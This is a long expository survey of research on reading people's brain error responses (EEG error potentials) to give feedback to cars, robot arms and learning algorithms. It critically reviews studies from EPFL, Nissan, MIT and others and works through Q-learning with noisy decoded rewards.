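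With live feedback, the robot found the target within 60 steps in 81 percent of runs on the open map, barely more than the 80 percent without feedback. On the map with obstacles, it succeeded in 85 percent of runs with feedback and 69 percent without. However, the results without feedback came from thousands of simulated runs, while each person guided the robot through the same 19 searches on each map. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how hard those searches were. A fairer test would run the robot without feedback on the same 19 searches.

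When the robot made several wrong moves in a row in the live recordings, the brain response weakened over the first four, which could be a problem for the Bayesian methods. Perrin's update assumes that the decoder is equally reliable every time, so it would give a second "no error" as much weight as the first even if the response had faded. A designer could reduce this risk by giving less weight to repeated answers about the same action, or by asking for a button press when the answers stay unclear.

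## What has been shown with cars?

Zhang, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) tested the car that shows its driver an arrow before a junction. They recorded 22 people in a simulator and eight in a car on a real road, as described in *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task*. The study was part of EPFL's project with Nissan. *Decoding neural correlates of cognitive states to enhance driving experience* (Chavarriaga, Ušćumlić and colleagues, 2018) reviews it along with the project's other experiments.

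### Judging an arrow at the wheel

The simulator showed the road on three 3D screens. Springs and a fluid damper provided the steering wheel's resistance, because an electric motor could have disturbed the EEG. The real car was an Infiniti with driver assistance switched off. For safety, the team used a closed road with no other vehicles. In both settings, drivers wore 64 electrodes on the scalp and a few more around the eyes.

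Road signs told the driver which way to turn at the next junction. As she approached it, grey arrows appeared for all the possible directions. One second later, one of them turned green, as if the car had predicted her turn, but the researchers had chosen it. They made the green arrow match the sign 70 percent of the time and contradict it the other 30 percent. Each driver saw about 150 of these choices.

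Anything that suddenly appears on a screen evokes a brain response, so the team showed all the arrows in grey first. This let them separate the response to seeing arrows from the response to the car's choice, shown in green. The EEG after the grey arrows was the same whether the green arrow that followed was right or wrong. Between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after the green arrow appeared, the EEG differed between the two cases, mostly over the front and middle of the head.

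The decoder used linear discriminant analysis on voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds after the green arrow. On reactions not used in training, its accuracy was 69.8 percent in the simulator and 68.2 percent in the real car. Zhang and colleagues also ran it live while people drove, with similar results in both settings.

These accuracies are no better than the 70 percent that a system would score by always assuming agreement. The AUC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how common wrong arrows are. It was 0.729 in the simulator and 0.682 in the real car, compared with 0.5 for chance. The brain signal therefore contained only a little information about whether the arrow was wrong.

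A rough calculation shows how useful the decoder could be in a car. If its scores for right and wrong arrows follow two bell curves of equal width, and the designer allows false alarms on 10 percent of right arrows, the decoder would detect about 27 percent of wrong arrows with the AUC from the real car and about 34 percent with the AUC from the simulator. At the experiment's error rate, slightly more than half of the alarms in the real car would be correct.

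Zhang and colleagues intend the driver to keep steering, with her reaction only helping the car decide what assistance to prepare. For example, if the car predicts a left turn and detects no error potential, it could prepare to help with that turn. If the car misread her reaction, she would lose some help that she can do without.

Encouragingly, the signal was still detectable in a real car, where the driver's steering and looking around added noise. The team dealt with this noise simply, by discarding trials or electrodes with excessive voltages, and according to the review, better cleaning should improve the decoding. But the road was empty, and the drivers had not chosen where to go. A wrong arrow contradicted a sign they had just read, so the decoder may have picked up a mismatch between two symbols. A driver on her own route would have to compare the arrow with her plan, and she may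 not have made one yet when the arrow appears.

### Predicting what the driver will do

Much of the project was about a different kind of signal. When someone expects to act soon, a slow negative wave builds up over the top of the head, and a similar wave can start as much as a second before an unprompted movement. A decoder can use these waves to predict what the driver is about to do, but not to detect whether she likes what the car is doing.

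Chavarriaga and colleagues give these results, including one from another group, led by Stefan Haufe:

| Experiment | People | What the decoder detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, countdown to a signal | 18 | Getting ready to brake or accelerate | AUC 0.83 for braking, 0.78 for accelerating |
| Real car, traffic lights | 8 | The same | AUC 0.72 for braking, 0.88 for accelerating (one driver) |
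| Simulator, empty road | 6 | An upcoming lane change | 79.4% detected, 0.61 seconds ahead on average |
| Simulator, emergency braking (Haufe) | not given | An emergency stop | Detected 0.13 seconds before the driver braked |

In the countdown experiment, people drove at 100 km/h while the numbers from 4 to 1 appeared on the screen, followed by an instruction to accelerate or brake. The decoder compared the last interval, when drivers knew they were about to act, with the earlier ones. It used only EEG recorded at least 0.2 seconds before the instruction, to give the car time to respond. But drivers could tell from the countdown exactly when to get ready, which they seldom can in ordinary traffic.

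The lane changes were closer to ordinary driving in that the drivers chose when to make them. The review doesn't give a false-alarm rate for them, so it is unclear how often a car would have prepared for a lane change that the driver wasn't planning. Emergency braking offers the clearest benefit, though it leaves the least time. At 100 km/h, a car covers 3.6 metres in 0.13 seconds.

In Marc's *A smart car that can read brain signals* (2018), EPFL's José Millán, who led the project, explained how a car might use such signals. If the driver is getting ready to brake for a red light, the car starts braking 0.2 to 0.5 seconds before she does. If her brain shows no intention of braking, the car warns her about the light. The absence of a signal is as weak a basis for this warning as it is for assuming that the user agrees. Even with the AUC of 0.83 from the simulator, the car would often warn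 drivers who had already seen the light.

At a junction, the driver's preparation to move and her reaction to the car's suggestion are useful signals at different times. Several seconds before the turn, she has not begun to prepare a movement, so an action decoder has nothing to detect, but the car can show an arrow and read her reaction. Once she is about to turn the wheel, an action decoder could let the car help a fraction of a second sooner, but it is late to use an arrow to find out which way she wants to go.

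### Nissan's Brain-to-Vehicle

EPFL delivered its interface to Nissan in 2014. In January 2018, Nissan (2018) presented a prototype called Brain-to-Vehicle, or B2V, with two functions. "Predict" would detect that the driver was about to move and start steering or slowing the car 0.2 to 0.5 seconds before she did. "Detect" would pick up her discomfort while the car was driving itself and change its driving style. In its announcement, Nissan gave no accuracy figures for either function and did not explain how the system would recognise discomfort. Discomfort is also broader than disagreement, since a passenger can want to turn left and still feel uncomfortable with how fast the car takes the corner.

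In GoAuto's *CES Nissan B2V tech expected to make production*, Nissan's executive vice-president, Daniele Schillaci, said the technology could predict when the driver would next act, but not what she would do. If a prediction was wrong, he said, the car's ordinary safety systems would prevent a collision. He expected B2V to reach production cars one day, "but I cannot tell you when".

Nissan's brain-to-vehicle (B2V) technology does not appear to have reached a production car. Nissan added it to a concept car, the IMx Kuro (Billington, 2018, *Nissan adds Brain-to-Vehicle technology to IMx*), and planned a demonstration in Shanghai the following year (Electric Cars Report, *Nissan shares vision for future mobility at CES Asia 2019*). The research then moved towards motor racing. At the end of the 2020/21 season, Nissan launched Brain to Performance, a programme to study and train its drivers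 in Formula E, an electric car championship. Lucian Gheorghe, who had led the work on B2V, also led this programme. Nissan (2023) reported that the training had improved the drivers' cognitive functions. *How the brain revs up to make racing drivers go faster* (University of Essex, 2025) describes Gheorghe's more recent work on how brain activity changes as novices learn to race. For ordinary drivers, Nissan (2025) plans to launch a new assistance system in Japan in fiscal 2027, based on laser scanners and AI software from the company Wayve.

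Nissan found a use for the error signal, the response of a brain circuit when expectations are not met. In *How Nissan could shape the future of driver development in Formula E*, Gheorghe told Wood that his team could use it to label events in the car, such as a navigation suggestion or a way of braking, according to whether "the driver agreed with that action or did not agree".

Labelling events for later study is much easier than responding to them on the road, because engineers can combine many reactions to the same event. Assuming the same bell curves as before, averaging the decoder's scores over 16 independent reactions would raise the real car's AUC from 0.682 to about 0.97. A carmaker could therefore use a weak decoder to find out which suggestions annoy its test drivers, even if it were too unreliable to cancel a turn on the road.

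### Passengers without a steering wheel

A driver who dislikes the arrow can turn the other way. A passenger in a self-driving car can't steer, and the car may finish the turn before she can press a button or voice an objection, so her brain's reaction could be more useful to the car than a driver's.

Bertheau and Herrmann (2025), in *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, looked for such a reaction during left turns across oncoming traffic. They chose this manoeuvre because people differ in how large a gap they consider safe. In a laboratory, 33 participants watched videos from the driver's seat of a simulated car. The video paused at the stop line, and participants indicated whether they would turn through the next gap or wait. The car then turned or waited, and they rated its behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).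 Each person did this 200 times over two days.

The researchers told participants that the car made elaborate decisions based on data. In fact, a random number generator made it follow the participant's choice half the time and go against it the other half. The car never had an accident.

When the car went against the participant's choice, the EEG was more negative between 0.25 and 0.43 seconds after the car began to move or failed to. Bertheau and Herrmann call this wave the N2, and it overlaps in time with the negative peaks in many error potentials. Three other parts of the response, two earlier and one later, showed no significant difference. The paper's conclusion also lists the earliest of these, the N1, as larger, but this contradicts its results. Participants rated the car's behaviour as less acceptable when it went against their choice, and larger drops in rating tended to go with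 larger changes in the N2 at the front of the head (r = 0.47).

Because the car went against the participants half of the time, the effect can't be due to disagreement being rare. But there is another possible explanation. Participants wanted to turn in about 70 percent of trials, while the car turned in only half of them. The average numbers of trials per person were therefore very uneven:

| | Car turned | Car waited |
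|---|---|---|
| Car followed the participant's choice | 69 | 30 |
| Car went against it | 30 | 69 |

The car usually stood still when it went against the participant's choice and drove off when it followed that choice. A view that suddenly starts moving evokes a brain response of its own, so part of the difference in the EEG may reflect movement. Bertheau and Herrmann instead find the larger N2 especially noteworthy because it mostly followed a car that did nothing, and they leave the influence of movement to further study. To separate the effect of disagreement from that of movement, one would compare agreement with disagreement separately for trials in which the car turned and trials in which it waited. The paper does this for the ratings, which were lower after disagreement in both cases, but its main EEG analysis pools turning and waiting.

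The study is also far from demonstrating a working BMI. Its result is a difference between averages of nearly 100 trials each, and Bertheau and Herrmann did not try to decode single reactions. The correlation with the ratings was measured across people, so it doesn't show that a given passenger's brain reacts more strongly to the turns she dislikes most. In a real car, she wouldn't be asked to commit to a choice just before each turn, and her reaction might be weaker as a result.

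### Detecting danger

In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) decoded single reactions, but to danger rather than to the car's decisions. They recruited 15 people and analysed data from 11. Participants sat as passengers in a driving simulator and watched 16 videos of about 15 minutes each, spread over four days. Every 40 to 60 seconds, a pedestrian might step out or stay on the pavement, or a car in the next lane might cut in or keep its distance.

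A neural network had two tasks. For risk prediction, it used EEG from 2 to 0.5 seconds before the event and had to tell whether another road user was close enough to become a hazard. For danger identification, it used EEG from just before the event to one second after it and had to tell whether something dangerous was happening. Its balanced accuracy, for which 50 percent is chance, depended strongly on the test:

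| Task | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | The same people | 95.3% |
| Danger identification | The same people | 85.0% |
| Danger identification | The same people on a different day | 77.0% |
| Danger identification | New people | 64.9% |

The highest figure is the hardest to interpret. The "safe" EEG came from parts of the video at least five seconds from any event, while the "risky" EEG came from the approach to another vehicle or a pedestrian. The two kinds of video looked different, so the network could have told them apart by detecting that the passenger was watching something, whether or not it worried her. The car's cameras can already detect a nearby pedestrian. Yang and colleagues also don't report testing risk prediction on a different day or on new people, and danger identification was much less accurate in both cases.

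Danger identification is a better test because some harmless events closely resembled the dangerous ones. The network did best when other cars cut in (88.0 percent) and less well with pedestrians (79.9 percent) and emergency braking by vehicles ahead (77.8 percent). The average brain response to the braking events was also weaker or later. Yang and colleagues suggest that these events are harder to notice and that some passengers don't mind driving close to the car in front.

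Such differences between passengers are what a car should learn about, but the study's labels leave them out because each label came from the script of the video. If a passenger calmly watched a car cut in, the correct answer was still "dangerous", and a decoder that recognised her calm would have been marked wrong. Training on these labels teaches a decoder to recognise hazardous traffic from the passenger's brain signals. Its output might provide a check on the car's sensors, or extra data for training driving software, which Yang and colleagues also have in mind. It doesn't show whether the passenger approves of the car's driving.

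### Disagreement, fear or surprise?

A passenger can disagree with the car without being afraid, and she can be frightened by something that the car handles perfectly. The right response for the car differs from case to case:

| What happens | Does she disagree? | Is she afraid? | Is she surprised? | What should the car do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car lets a wide gap go by | Yes | No | Perhaps | Accept such gaps in future |
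| A child runs into the road and the car stops in time | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing different |
| The car squeezes through a small gap, as it does every morning | Yes | Yes | No | Wait for larger gaps |

If the car treated every strong reaction as disagreement, it might learn from the second case that it should not have braked. If it responded only to surprise, it would miss the third case.

Bertheau and Herrmann come closest to measuring disagreement, because they compare the car's behaviour with what each person wanted. Fear probably doesn't explain their result, since the car mostly went against people by waiting. Surprise is harder to rule out, because a participant who has just pressed "turn" may expect the car to turn, even if it has ignored her half of the time. Yang and colleagues measure something closer to surprise or alarm. They identify the main response to dangerous events as a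 P300 and interpret it as a sign that the passenger has recognised something unexpected and potentially hazardous. Their design doesn't separate responses to the hazard from responses to how the car handled it.

The brain's response to disagreement may also change with the situation. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann studied largely the same participants using moral dilemmas in which a crash was unavoidable and a supposed AI chose whom to spare. When its choice differed from the participant's, the EEG was more positive from 0.32 to 0.42 seconds and again from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. In the left-turn task, disagreement had made the EEG more negative in a window that includes the first of these periods. A decoder trained on disagreement at junctions could therefore misclassify it in another situation.

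An experiment could separate the three reactions by showing passengers the same hazard many times, with the car handling it well half the time and badly the other half. A response to the hazard itself would appear in both cases, while a response to the car's decision would differ between them. Asking passengers beforehand what they expected would help to identify surprise.

### Passengers in real vehicles

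Experiments with passengers in moving cars have mostly measured general feelings during a ride. In *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* (2022), a human drove the car for part of the time and it drove itself for the rest. The researchers used EEG to compare passengers' brain rhythms on the left and right sides of the forehead, a common but indirect measure of whether people feel drawn to something or want to avoid it. The 31 people in the analysis showed more avoidance when the car drove itself. The researchers excluded the EEG of seven others because of excessive movement or technical faults such as lost connections.

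*Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events* (2025) added deer and human dummies as sudden obstacles on a closed track. The EEG again suggested a moderate preference for a human driver. During the unexpected events, passengers blinked less, and their eye and head movements changed. A car could measure these changes with a camera, but they are no better than EEG for telling a frightened passenger from one who disagrees.

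*User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes a test in real traffic, in a busy area with a 50 km/h speed limit. Passengers of a self-driving car wore a headband with four EEG channels, a smartwatch and a belt that measured their breathing. The EEG correlated only slightly with data from the car, and the headband's recordings were inconsistent. A laboratory cap might have given better data, but its electrodes stick out from the head, and the researchers were wary of using them in a car that might brake hard. They left EEG out of their later studies.

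## What has been shown with robot arms that pick and sort objects?

In EPFL's road test, the decoder read drivers' reactions live, but its output did not change what the car did. A robot arm is easier to put in a closed loop, where the decoded signal changes what the machine does while the person watches. Researchers at MIT and Boston University did this with Baxter, a humanoid robot. "All you have to do is mentally agree or disagree" with the robot, Daniela Rus said in MIT News' *Brain-controlled robots*.

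### A choice between two objects

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, seated each person half a metre from Baxter, with one possible target on the left and another on the right. A trial went as follows:

1. A light showed the person which target was correct. The software then picked a target for Baxter at random, with a 70 percent chance of picking the correct one.
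2. The arm moved sideways towards its choice. As it left the table, it released a switch, which gave the decoder an exact starting time.
3. The EEG system recorded for 800 milliseconds, and the decoder took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to reach a decision.
4. If the decoder found no error potential, the arm reached forward to the target it had chosen. If it found one, the arm switched to the other target and the face on the screen looked embarrassed.

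Twelve people took part. None had trained for the task, and only one had used an EEG system before. Seven watched Baxter, whose movements did not depend on their EEG. The other five corrected the robot in the closed loop, but the researchers excluded one who had been in a meditative state, so the closed-loop results come from four people. Each spent nine minutes on 50 trials that supplied examples for the decoder, then began correcting the robot. The team retrained the decoder after each additional block of 50 trials.

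The decoder did poorly. The team later trained and tested it on recordings of whole closed-loop sessions, about 190 trials per person, and it was right 64 percent of the time. Its live performance was lower because it could learn only from earlier blocks. With randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing to learn, accuracy was 56 percent, so the EEG contained some information about the person's reaction. But Baxter's first choice was right 70 percent of the time, so the robot would have reached the correct target more often by keeping that choice than by following the decoder.

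One likely reason is the shortage of examples. The first 50 trials contained only about 15 wrong choices, and the decoder described each reaction with 199 features. The researchers also set its threshold to treat a missed error as worse than a false alarm. But in this task both mistakes sent the arm to the wrong object, and the decoder had more than twice as many chances to raise a false alarm because most first choices were right.

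The same accuracy would help a less reliable robot. In seven of the eight sessions in which people only watched, Baxter chose correctly half the time. The decoder was 65 percent accurate across those eight sessions, so acting on its labels would have improved Baxter's choices.

### The second error potential

The more promising result was that the decoder's mistakes can trigger a second error potential in the person's brain. Suppose Baxter starts towards the correct target, on the left, but the decoder wrongly detects an error. The arm then swings to the right, and the person's brain responds to this new mistake. The same can happen when Baxter starts towards the wrong target and the decoder misses the person's first reaction, so the arm keeps going.

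The second response was about twice as large as the first on average. After false alarms, its shape was also more consistent from person to person. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues suggest that people react more strongly because they are actively involved and know that the robot should obey them. They trained a separate decoder on these responses after the experiment:

| Response | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
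|---|---|---|
| First, to Baxter's choice | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| Second, all trials | 74.0% | 58.2% |
| Second, Baxter's first choice was right | 86.5% | 58.4% |
| Second, Baxter's first choice was wrong | 83.5% | 73.2% |

A second check could use this response to correct the first decision. After the arm had switched or carried on, the second decoder would look for another error potential, and the arm would change target if it found one. Because there are only two targets, the arm would end up at the correct one whenever the second decoder was right, even if the first was wrong. At 74 percent accuracy, Baxter would do better than the 64 percent it could reach with the first decoder alone and the 70 percent it reached without EEG. The improvement over no EEG is small, though, and is based on very few people. The 86.5 percent figure applies only when Baxter's first choice was right, and the decoder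 would be unnecessary if those cases could be identified in advance.

The high figures for the separate cases may also have a simpler cause. When Baxter's first choice was right, a misreading made the arm change direction and the face look embarrassed, while a correct reading let the arm carry on. If the decoder compared these two kinds of trial, it could have scored well by detecting the brain's response to the sudden change. That would give the robot no new information, since it made the change itself. Pooling all the trials weakens this cue, because after a wrong first choice the arm changes direction when the reading is correct. This may be one reason the pooled figure is lower.

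The team did not run the second check live. That would require recording more EEG while the arm was already reaching, so the arm would need to pause or move slowly. The second response is also harder to time, because the arm is in the air and no longer touches the switch. For their analysis, the researchers timed it using the usual delay between lift-off and the start of the second movement. Stephanie Gil, one of the researchers, told MIT News that she expected accuracy to exceed 90 percent once the system could recognise second errors in real time. She also suggested that, in uncertain cases, a robot could deliberately provoke a reaction, for example by starting a movement to test whether the person objected.

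Others have used a second error potential live, though not with a robot arm. In a doctoral thesis, Cruz describes software that corrected its own choice after one error potential and then used another to check the correction. This significantly increased accuracy and the rate at which users could convey information.

### Adding hand gestures

In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018), Baxter moved a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage, again with a 70 percent chance of choosing the right one. A "no" still left two possibilities, so people selected the right target with hand gestures.

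If the decoder detected an error potential, the robot stopped and a light showed which target it had chosen. The person then bent their right wrist one way or the other to move the selection left or right. Electrodes on the forearm picked up the muscles' electrical activity, which a second decoder used to recognise the gesture. After 3.5 seconds without another gesture, the robot went on to the selected target. If the first decoder found no error potential, the robot kept going, but the person could interrupt it with a gesture at any time.

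Seven people used the system without training, and both decoders had learned only from other people's data. The robot's first choice was right in 69.5 percent of trials, and its final choice in 97.3 percent. But the brain decoder was right only about 54 percent of the time, according to Achanccaray and colleagues, so it can't have contributed much to this improvement.

A rough calculation shows how little the decoder helped. Suppose it recognised right and wrong choices equally well, at 54 percent each. In 1,000 trials, Baxter would make about 305 wrong choices. The decoder would stop the robot after 165 of them and miss the other 140, but it would also stop the robot after 320 right choices. So only 34 percent of its stops would be justified, hardly more than if it had stopped the robot at random. The robot actually ended up at the wrong target in only about 27 of every 1,000 trials, so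 people must have corrected most of the missed errors with gestures.

The gesture decoder also made errors, but they did less harm. It missed about a third of left gestures and 15 percent of right ones, mostly when people made several in quick succession, but people could repeat a missed gesture. The decoder rarely confused left with right, and in five hours of recordings it registered only 17 gestures that nobody had made. When the robot ended up at the wrong target, it was usually because the system had detected no gesture.

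The brain signal did not save time either. When the decoder detected an error and the person then chose a target, the trial took 8.2 seconds longer than one in which nobody intervened. When the decoder detected nothing and the person interrupted the robot, the trial took 5.6 seconds longer. The comparison isn't exact, because some trials may have needed more gestures than others. The researchers did not repeat the task with gestures alone, which they would have needed to do to find out whether the EEG contributed anything.

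In principle, the EEG could give the robot an earlier warning than a gesture. The system had the EEG data it needed for a decision 0.8 seconds after the arm began to move. It recognised a gesture about 1.1 seconds after the hand began to move, and the person first had to notice the mistake and react. A more accurate brain decoder could therefore stop the arm sooner, so that gestures would be needed only to select the target. DelPreto and colleagues planned to train the next decoder on data from more people.

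As with the jaw clench in the kitchen-robot study, a reliable second signal can also help a weak decoder when the user is giving commands. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot arm that people controlled by imagining movements. The decoder was right 70 percent of the time on recorded data and 86 percent in live use. The paper attributes the improvement to the live system combining several successive readings and letting users cancel a misread command by looking away.

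### Emergency stops in assembly

Gestures are less practical for a factory worker who is holding a part in both hands. *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration* (Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues, 2021) therefore examined whether a worker's EEG could trigger an emergency stop. The 21 participants wore a mobile EEG headset while doing ten assembly tasks with a robot arm. The researchers staged three kinds of emergency, in which the robot dropped a part, crushed it against the table or moved unexpectedly.

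The brain's responses to the three emergencies were very similar. This suits an emergency stop, because the robot should halt whatever has gone wrong. Buerkle and colleagues report high accuracy, and Achanccaray and colleagues add that a window of 250 milliseconds worked best, much shorter than the 800 milliseconds used with Baxter. However, the team analysed the recordings afterwards, so no worker's brain signal stopped the robot.

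Because an emergency can happen at any time, a live system would have to check the EEG continuously, and false alarms would add up. A decoder that checked consecutive 250-millisecond windows would make four decisions a second, or 14,400 an hour. If it wrongly detected an emergency in one window out of 1,000, it would stop the robot needlessly about 14 times an hour. To keep false alarms to one per eight-hour shift, it could raise one in only about every 115,000 windows.

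The signal may also reflect alarm more than disagreement. A falling part makes a noise, and the headset can pick up muscle activity when a worker flinches. This hardly matters for an emergency stop, as long as the signal comes early enough. Stopping the arm as it begins to press on something could prevent damage, but stopping it after it has dropped a part achieves little. Buerkle and colleagues intend the system to supplement a robot's existing safety equipment, so the worker would still have that protection if the system missed a reaction.

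Experienced workers might react differently from the participants, who had never worked with robots. Attention also affects the brain's response. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a robot arm to play a game while doing mental arithmetic, and the arm stopped unexpectedly in a third of the trials. The brain's response to these stops was smaller when the arithmetic was harder. A worker concentrating on a difficult assembly step might therefore produce a weaker signal when the robot makes a mistake.

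A team at Oklahoma State University is also working on robots that slow down, stop or hand back control when they detect an error potential. Electronics For You's *Robots That Catch Mistakes Early* describes a response "within milliseconds". That can be true only of the computation, because the brain's response takes longer to appear.

### Judging a surgical robot

Baxter's choice was clear from a single movement, but in many tasks a person has to watch the whole action to tell whether the robot did well. Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating robotic actions*, studied this with videos of a robot practising on a model torso with artificial organs. The robot used a rod in place of a scalpel and had to press it against a marked spot or slide it along a marked line. Lights on the organ went out if the robot pressed hard enough in the right place; otherwise, some or all of them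 stayed on.

Sixteen people with no surgical experience each watched 1,000 videos, 35 percent of which showed a poor action, and silently judged each one. The videos lasted 1.5 seconds. A decoder then tried to tell from single reactions whether the action had been good or poor, using one of three stretches of EEG:

| Time after the video began | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 seconds | 0.60 |
| 0.7 to 1.35 seconds | 0.58 |
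| 1.35 to 2 seconds | 0.67 |

Even the best result is no better than the one for the arrow in EPFL's real car. The averaged EEG also lacked the usual early peaks of an error potential. Lingelbach and colleagues think this is partly because participants had to keep checking the position, length and pressure of the cut. An action counted as good only if nothing went wrong before the end, so participants could make a final judgement only late in the action. They also had little stake in a robot's mistakes on a model torso.

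The late signal may also reflect more than people's judgement. By the end of a video, the lights were usually out after a good action and still on after a poor one, so the decoder may partly have detected what people saw. Lingelbach and colleagues acknowledge that the lights could have influenced the brain responses, but say that people without medical training needed them to judge the pressure. They suggest trying other cues, such as vibrations that represent pressure, and testing medical students or surgeons.

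A signal that arrives more than a second into the action may be too late to stop a surgical robot from cutting in the wrong place. For a faster response, the researchers propose combining EEG with eye movements and other bodily signals, and setting the threshold so that the robot stops even on weak evidence. Eye movements could also show when the observer first notices a problem, which would give the decoder a starting time that a video of continuous movement doesn't provide.

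A late signal can still help train a robot, because the robot can learn from an action after finishing it. Using brain signals is meant to spare surgeons the work of rating each movement, although they would still have to watch. Explicit ratings would be more reliable, at least for videos like these, since nine people in a preliminary test classified the robot's actions with high accuracy when they gave their answers openly.

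## How does a robot learn from a series of brain reactions?

When Baxter swung its arm to the other object, it corrected only that choice. It was just as likely to pick the wrong object on the next trial, because the person's reaction had changed the movement but not the rule that produced it.

Chavarriaga and Millán were early to change the rule itself, using recorded reactions from their cursor experiments. Each time the decoder detected an error, their software lowered the probability of repeating that move. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that the software learned the right moves from 40 to 50 reactions. Most later researchers have used reinforcement learning, which can also take into account where a move leads.

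### Q-learning from error potentials

One of the simplest methods, Q-learning, stores a number for every action in every state. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, the software updates this number:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward r is +1 if the decoder's label is "no error" and −1 if it is "error". The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action available there. The learning rate α determines how far one reaction moves the estimate. The expression in square brackets is the temporal difference error from Holroyd and Coles's theory. It has the same discount γ but uses values for actions instead of states.

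For example, a user might want a cursor on a row of five squares to reach square 5, but the software isn't given this target. All the values start at zero, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.4, the settings that Iturrate and colleagues chose for their experiments.

| Move | Label | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 (wrong) | "Error" | 0 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0) | Q(3, left) = −0.1 |
| 2 to 3 | "No error" | 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0) | Q(2, right) = 0.1 |
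| 3 to 4 | "Error" (misread) | 0 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0) | Q(3, right) = −0.1 |
| 4 to 5 (target) | "No error" | 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0) | Q(4, right) = 0.1 |
| Restart: 2 to 3 | "No error" | 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × (−0.1) − 0.1) | Q(2, right) = 0.186 |
| 3 to 4 | "No error" | −0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1) | Q(3, right) = 0.014 |

The misreading on the third move leaves "left" and "right" tied at square 3. On the next visit, the decoder reads the reaction correctly, which puts "right" ahead of "left". The misreading delays the cursor, but later reactions can outweigh it.

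If the cursor always took the action with the highest value, it might never try some of the others. Iturrate and colleagues therefore made every move random at first and gradually reduced the share of random moves to 20 percent.

### Why an unreliable decoder can be enough

A right action earns +1 when the decoder correctly leaves it alone and −1 when it raises a false alarm. A wrong action earns −1 when the decoder detects the error and +1 when it misses it. The average rewards are therefore:

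- right action: specificity − (1 − specificity) = 2 × specificity − 1
- wrong action: (1 − sensitivity) − sensitivity = 1 − 2 × sensitivity

The difference between them is

2 × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is positive whenever sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100 percent, or equivalently, when balanced accuracy is above 50 percent. If both are 73.5 percent, right actions receive an average reward of 0.47 and wrong ones receive −0.47. Any single reward may be misleading, but over many reactions the right action has the higher average.

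A less accurate decoder needs many more reactions to be equally reliable. With a decoder that is 73.5 percent accurate, a majority vote over five independent reactions to the same action is correct 88 percent of the time. Reaching 88 percent with a decoder that is 55 percent accurate takes nearly 140 reactions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same condition for language models that learn from unreliable pass-or-fail grades. Misgrading slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up, as long as the grades are better than chance. If they are worse than chance, the model learns to give wrong answers. Training runs on programming problems with deliberately corrupted grades showed the predicted switch. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports single runs in which the best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869 when the misgrading rate for both right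 and wrong answers rose from 5 to 30 percent.

Errors in decoding the user's brain signals slow learning. This matters more for robots than for a language model, which can practise on far more examples than a person can watch. The 2022 review of error potentials in reinforcement learning describes simulations by Schiatti and colleagues of a robot on a grid of 25 squares. While learning which target the user wanted, the robot needed three to five steps to reach it with a perfect decoder, seven with a decoder that was 80 percent accurate and 15 with one that was 60 percent accurate.

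### When more reactions do not help

The calculation assumes that the decoder has one misreading rate for all right actions and one for all wrong actions. If it is less accurate in some places, the robot usually learns more slowly there. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models whose answers are misgraded more often on some questions than on others. But a place where the decoder seldom reports errors looks more rewarding than it is, and γ passes some of that inflated value to neighbouring squares, which can draw the robot towards it.

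Misreadings are more harmful when they depend on the action. Suppose the user wants the arm to go left, but the decoder reads 60 percent of her reactions to this move as error signals, perhaps because her eyes follow the arm. It also detects only 30 percent of the error signals when the arm goes right. Moving left, the correct action, then earns −0.2 on average, while moving right earns +0.4. Even if the decoder is accurate everywhere else, more reactions to these moves only strengthen the robot's estimate that moving right is better.

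Novelty can have a similar effect, because error potentials shrink as people get used to a mistake. If sensitivity for a repeated mistake falls from 70 to 40 percent, the mistake's average reward rises from −0.4 to +0.2.

Once sensitivity is below one half, wrong actions earn a positive reward on average. Right actions can still earn more, but Q-learning maximises total reward, and a robot can collect more of it by putting off its arrival. Take a decoder with 30 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity, which is slightly better than chance. Right moves earn 0.6 and wrong moves 0.4. A robot next to the target earns 0.6 by stepping onto it, after which the attempt is over. With γ at 0.4, stepping away and back forever is worth

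(0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.76

so the robot learns to hover beside the target. A designer can prevent this by setting γ to zero, so that the robot considers only the next reward. It loses little foresight, because the user's reaction already takes into account whether a step leads towards her goal.

### From a cursor to a robot arm

Iturrate and colleagues used Q-learning in their experiment with a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Each of the 12 people taught the three devices on separate days. The cursor moved along a row of nine squares, with the target at one end. The simulated arm could move up, down, left or right between 13 positions, and the real arm, two metres away, pointed at 13 positions on a transparent panel.

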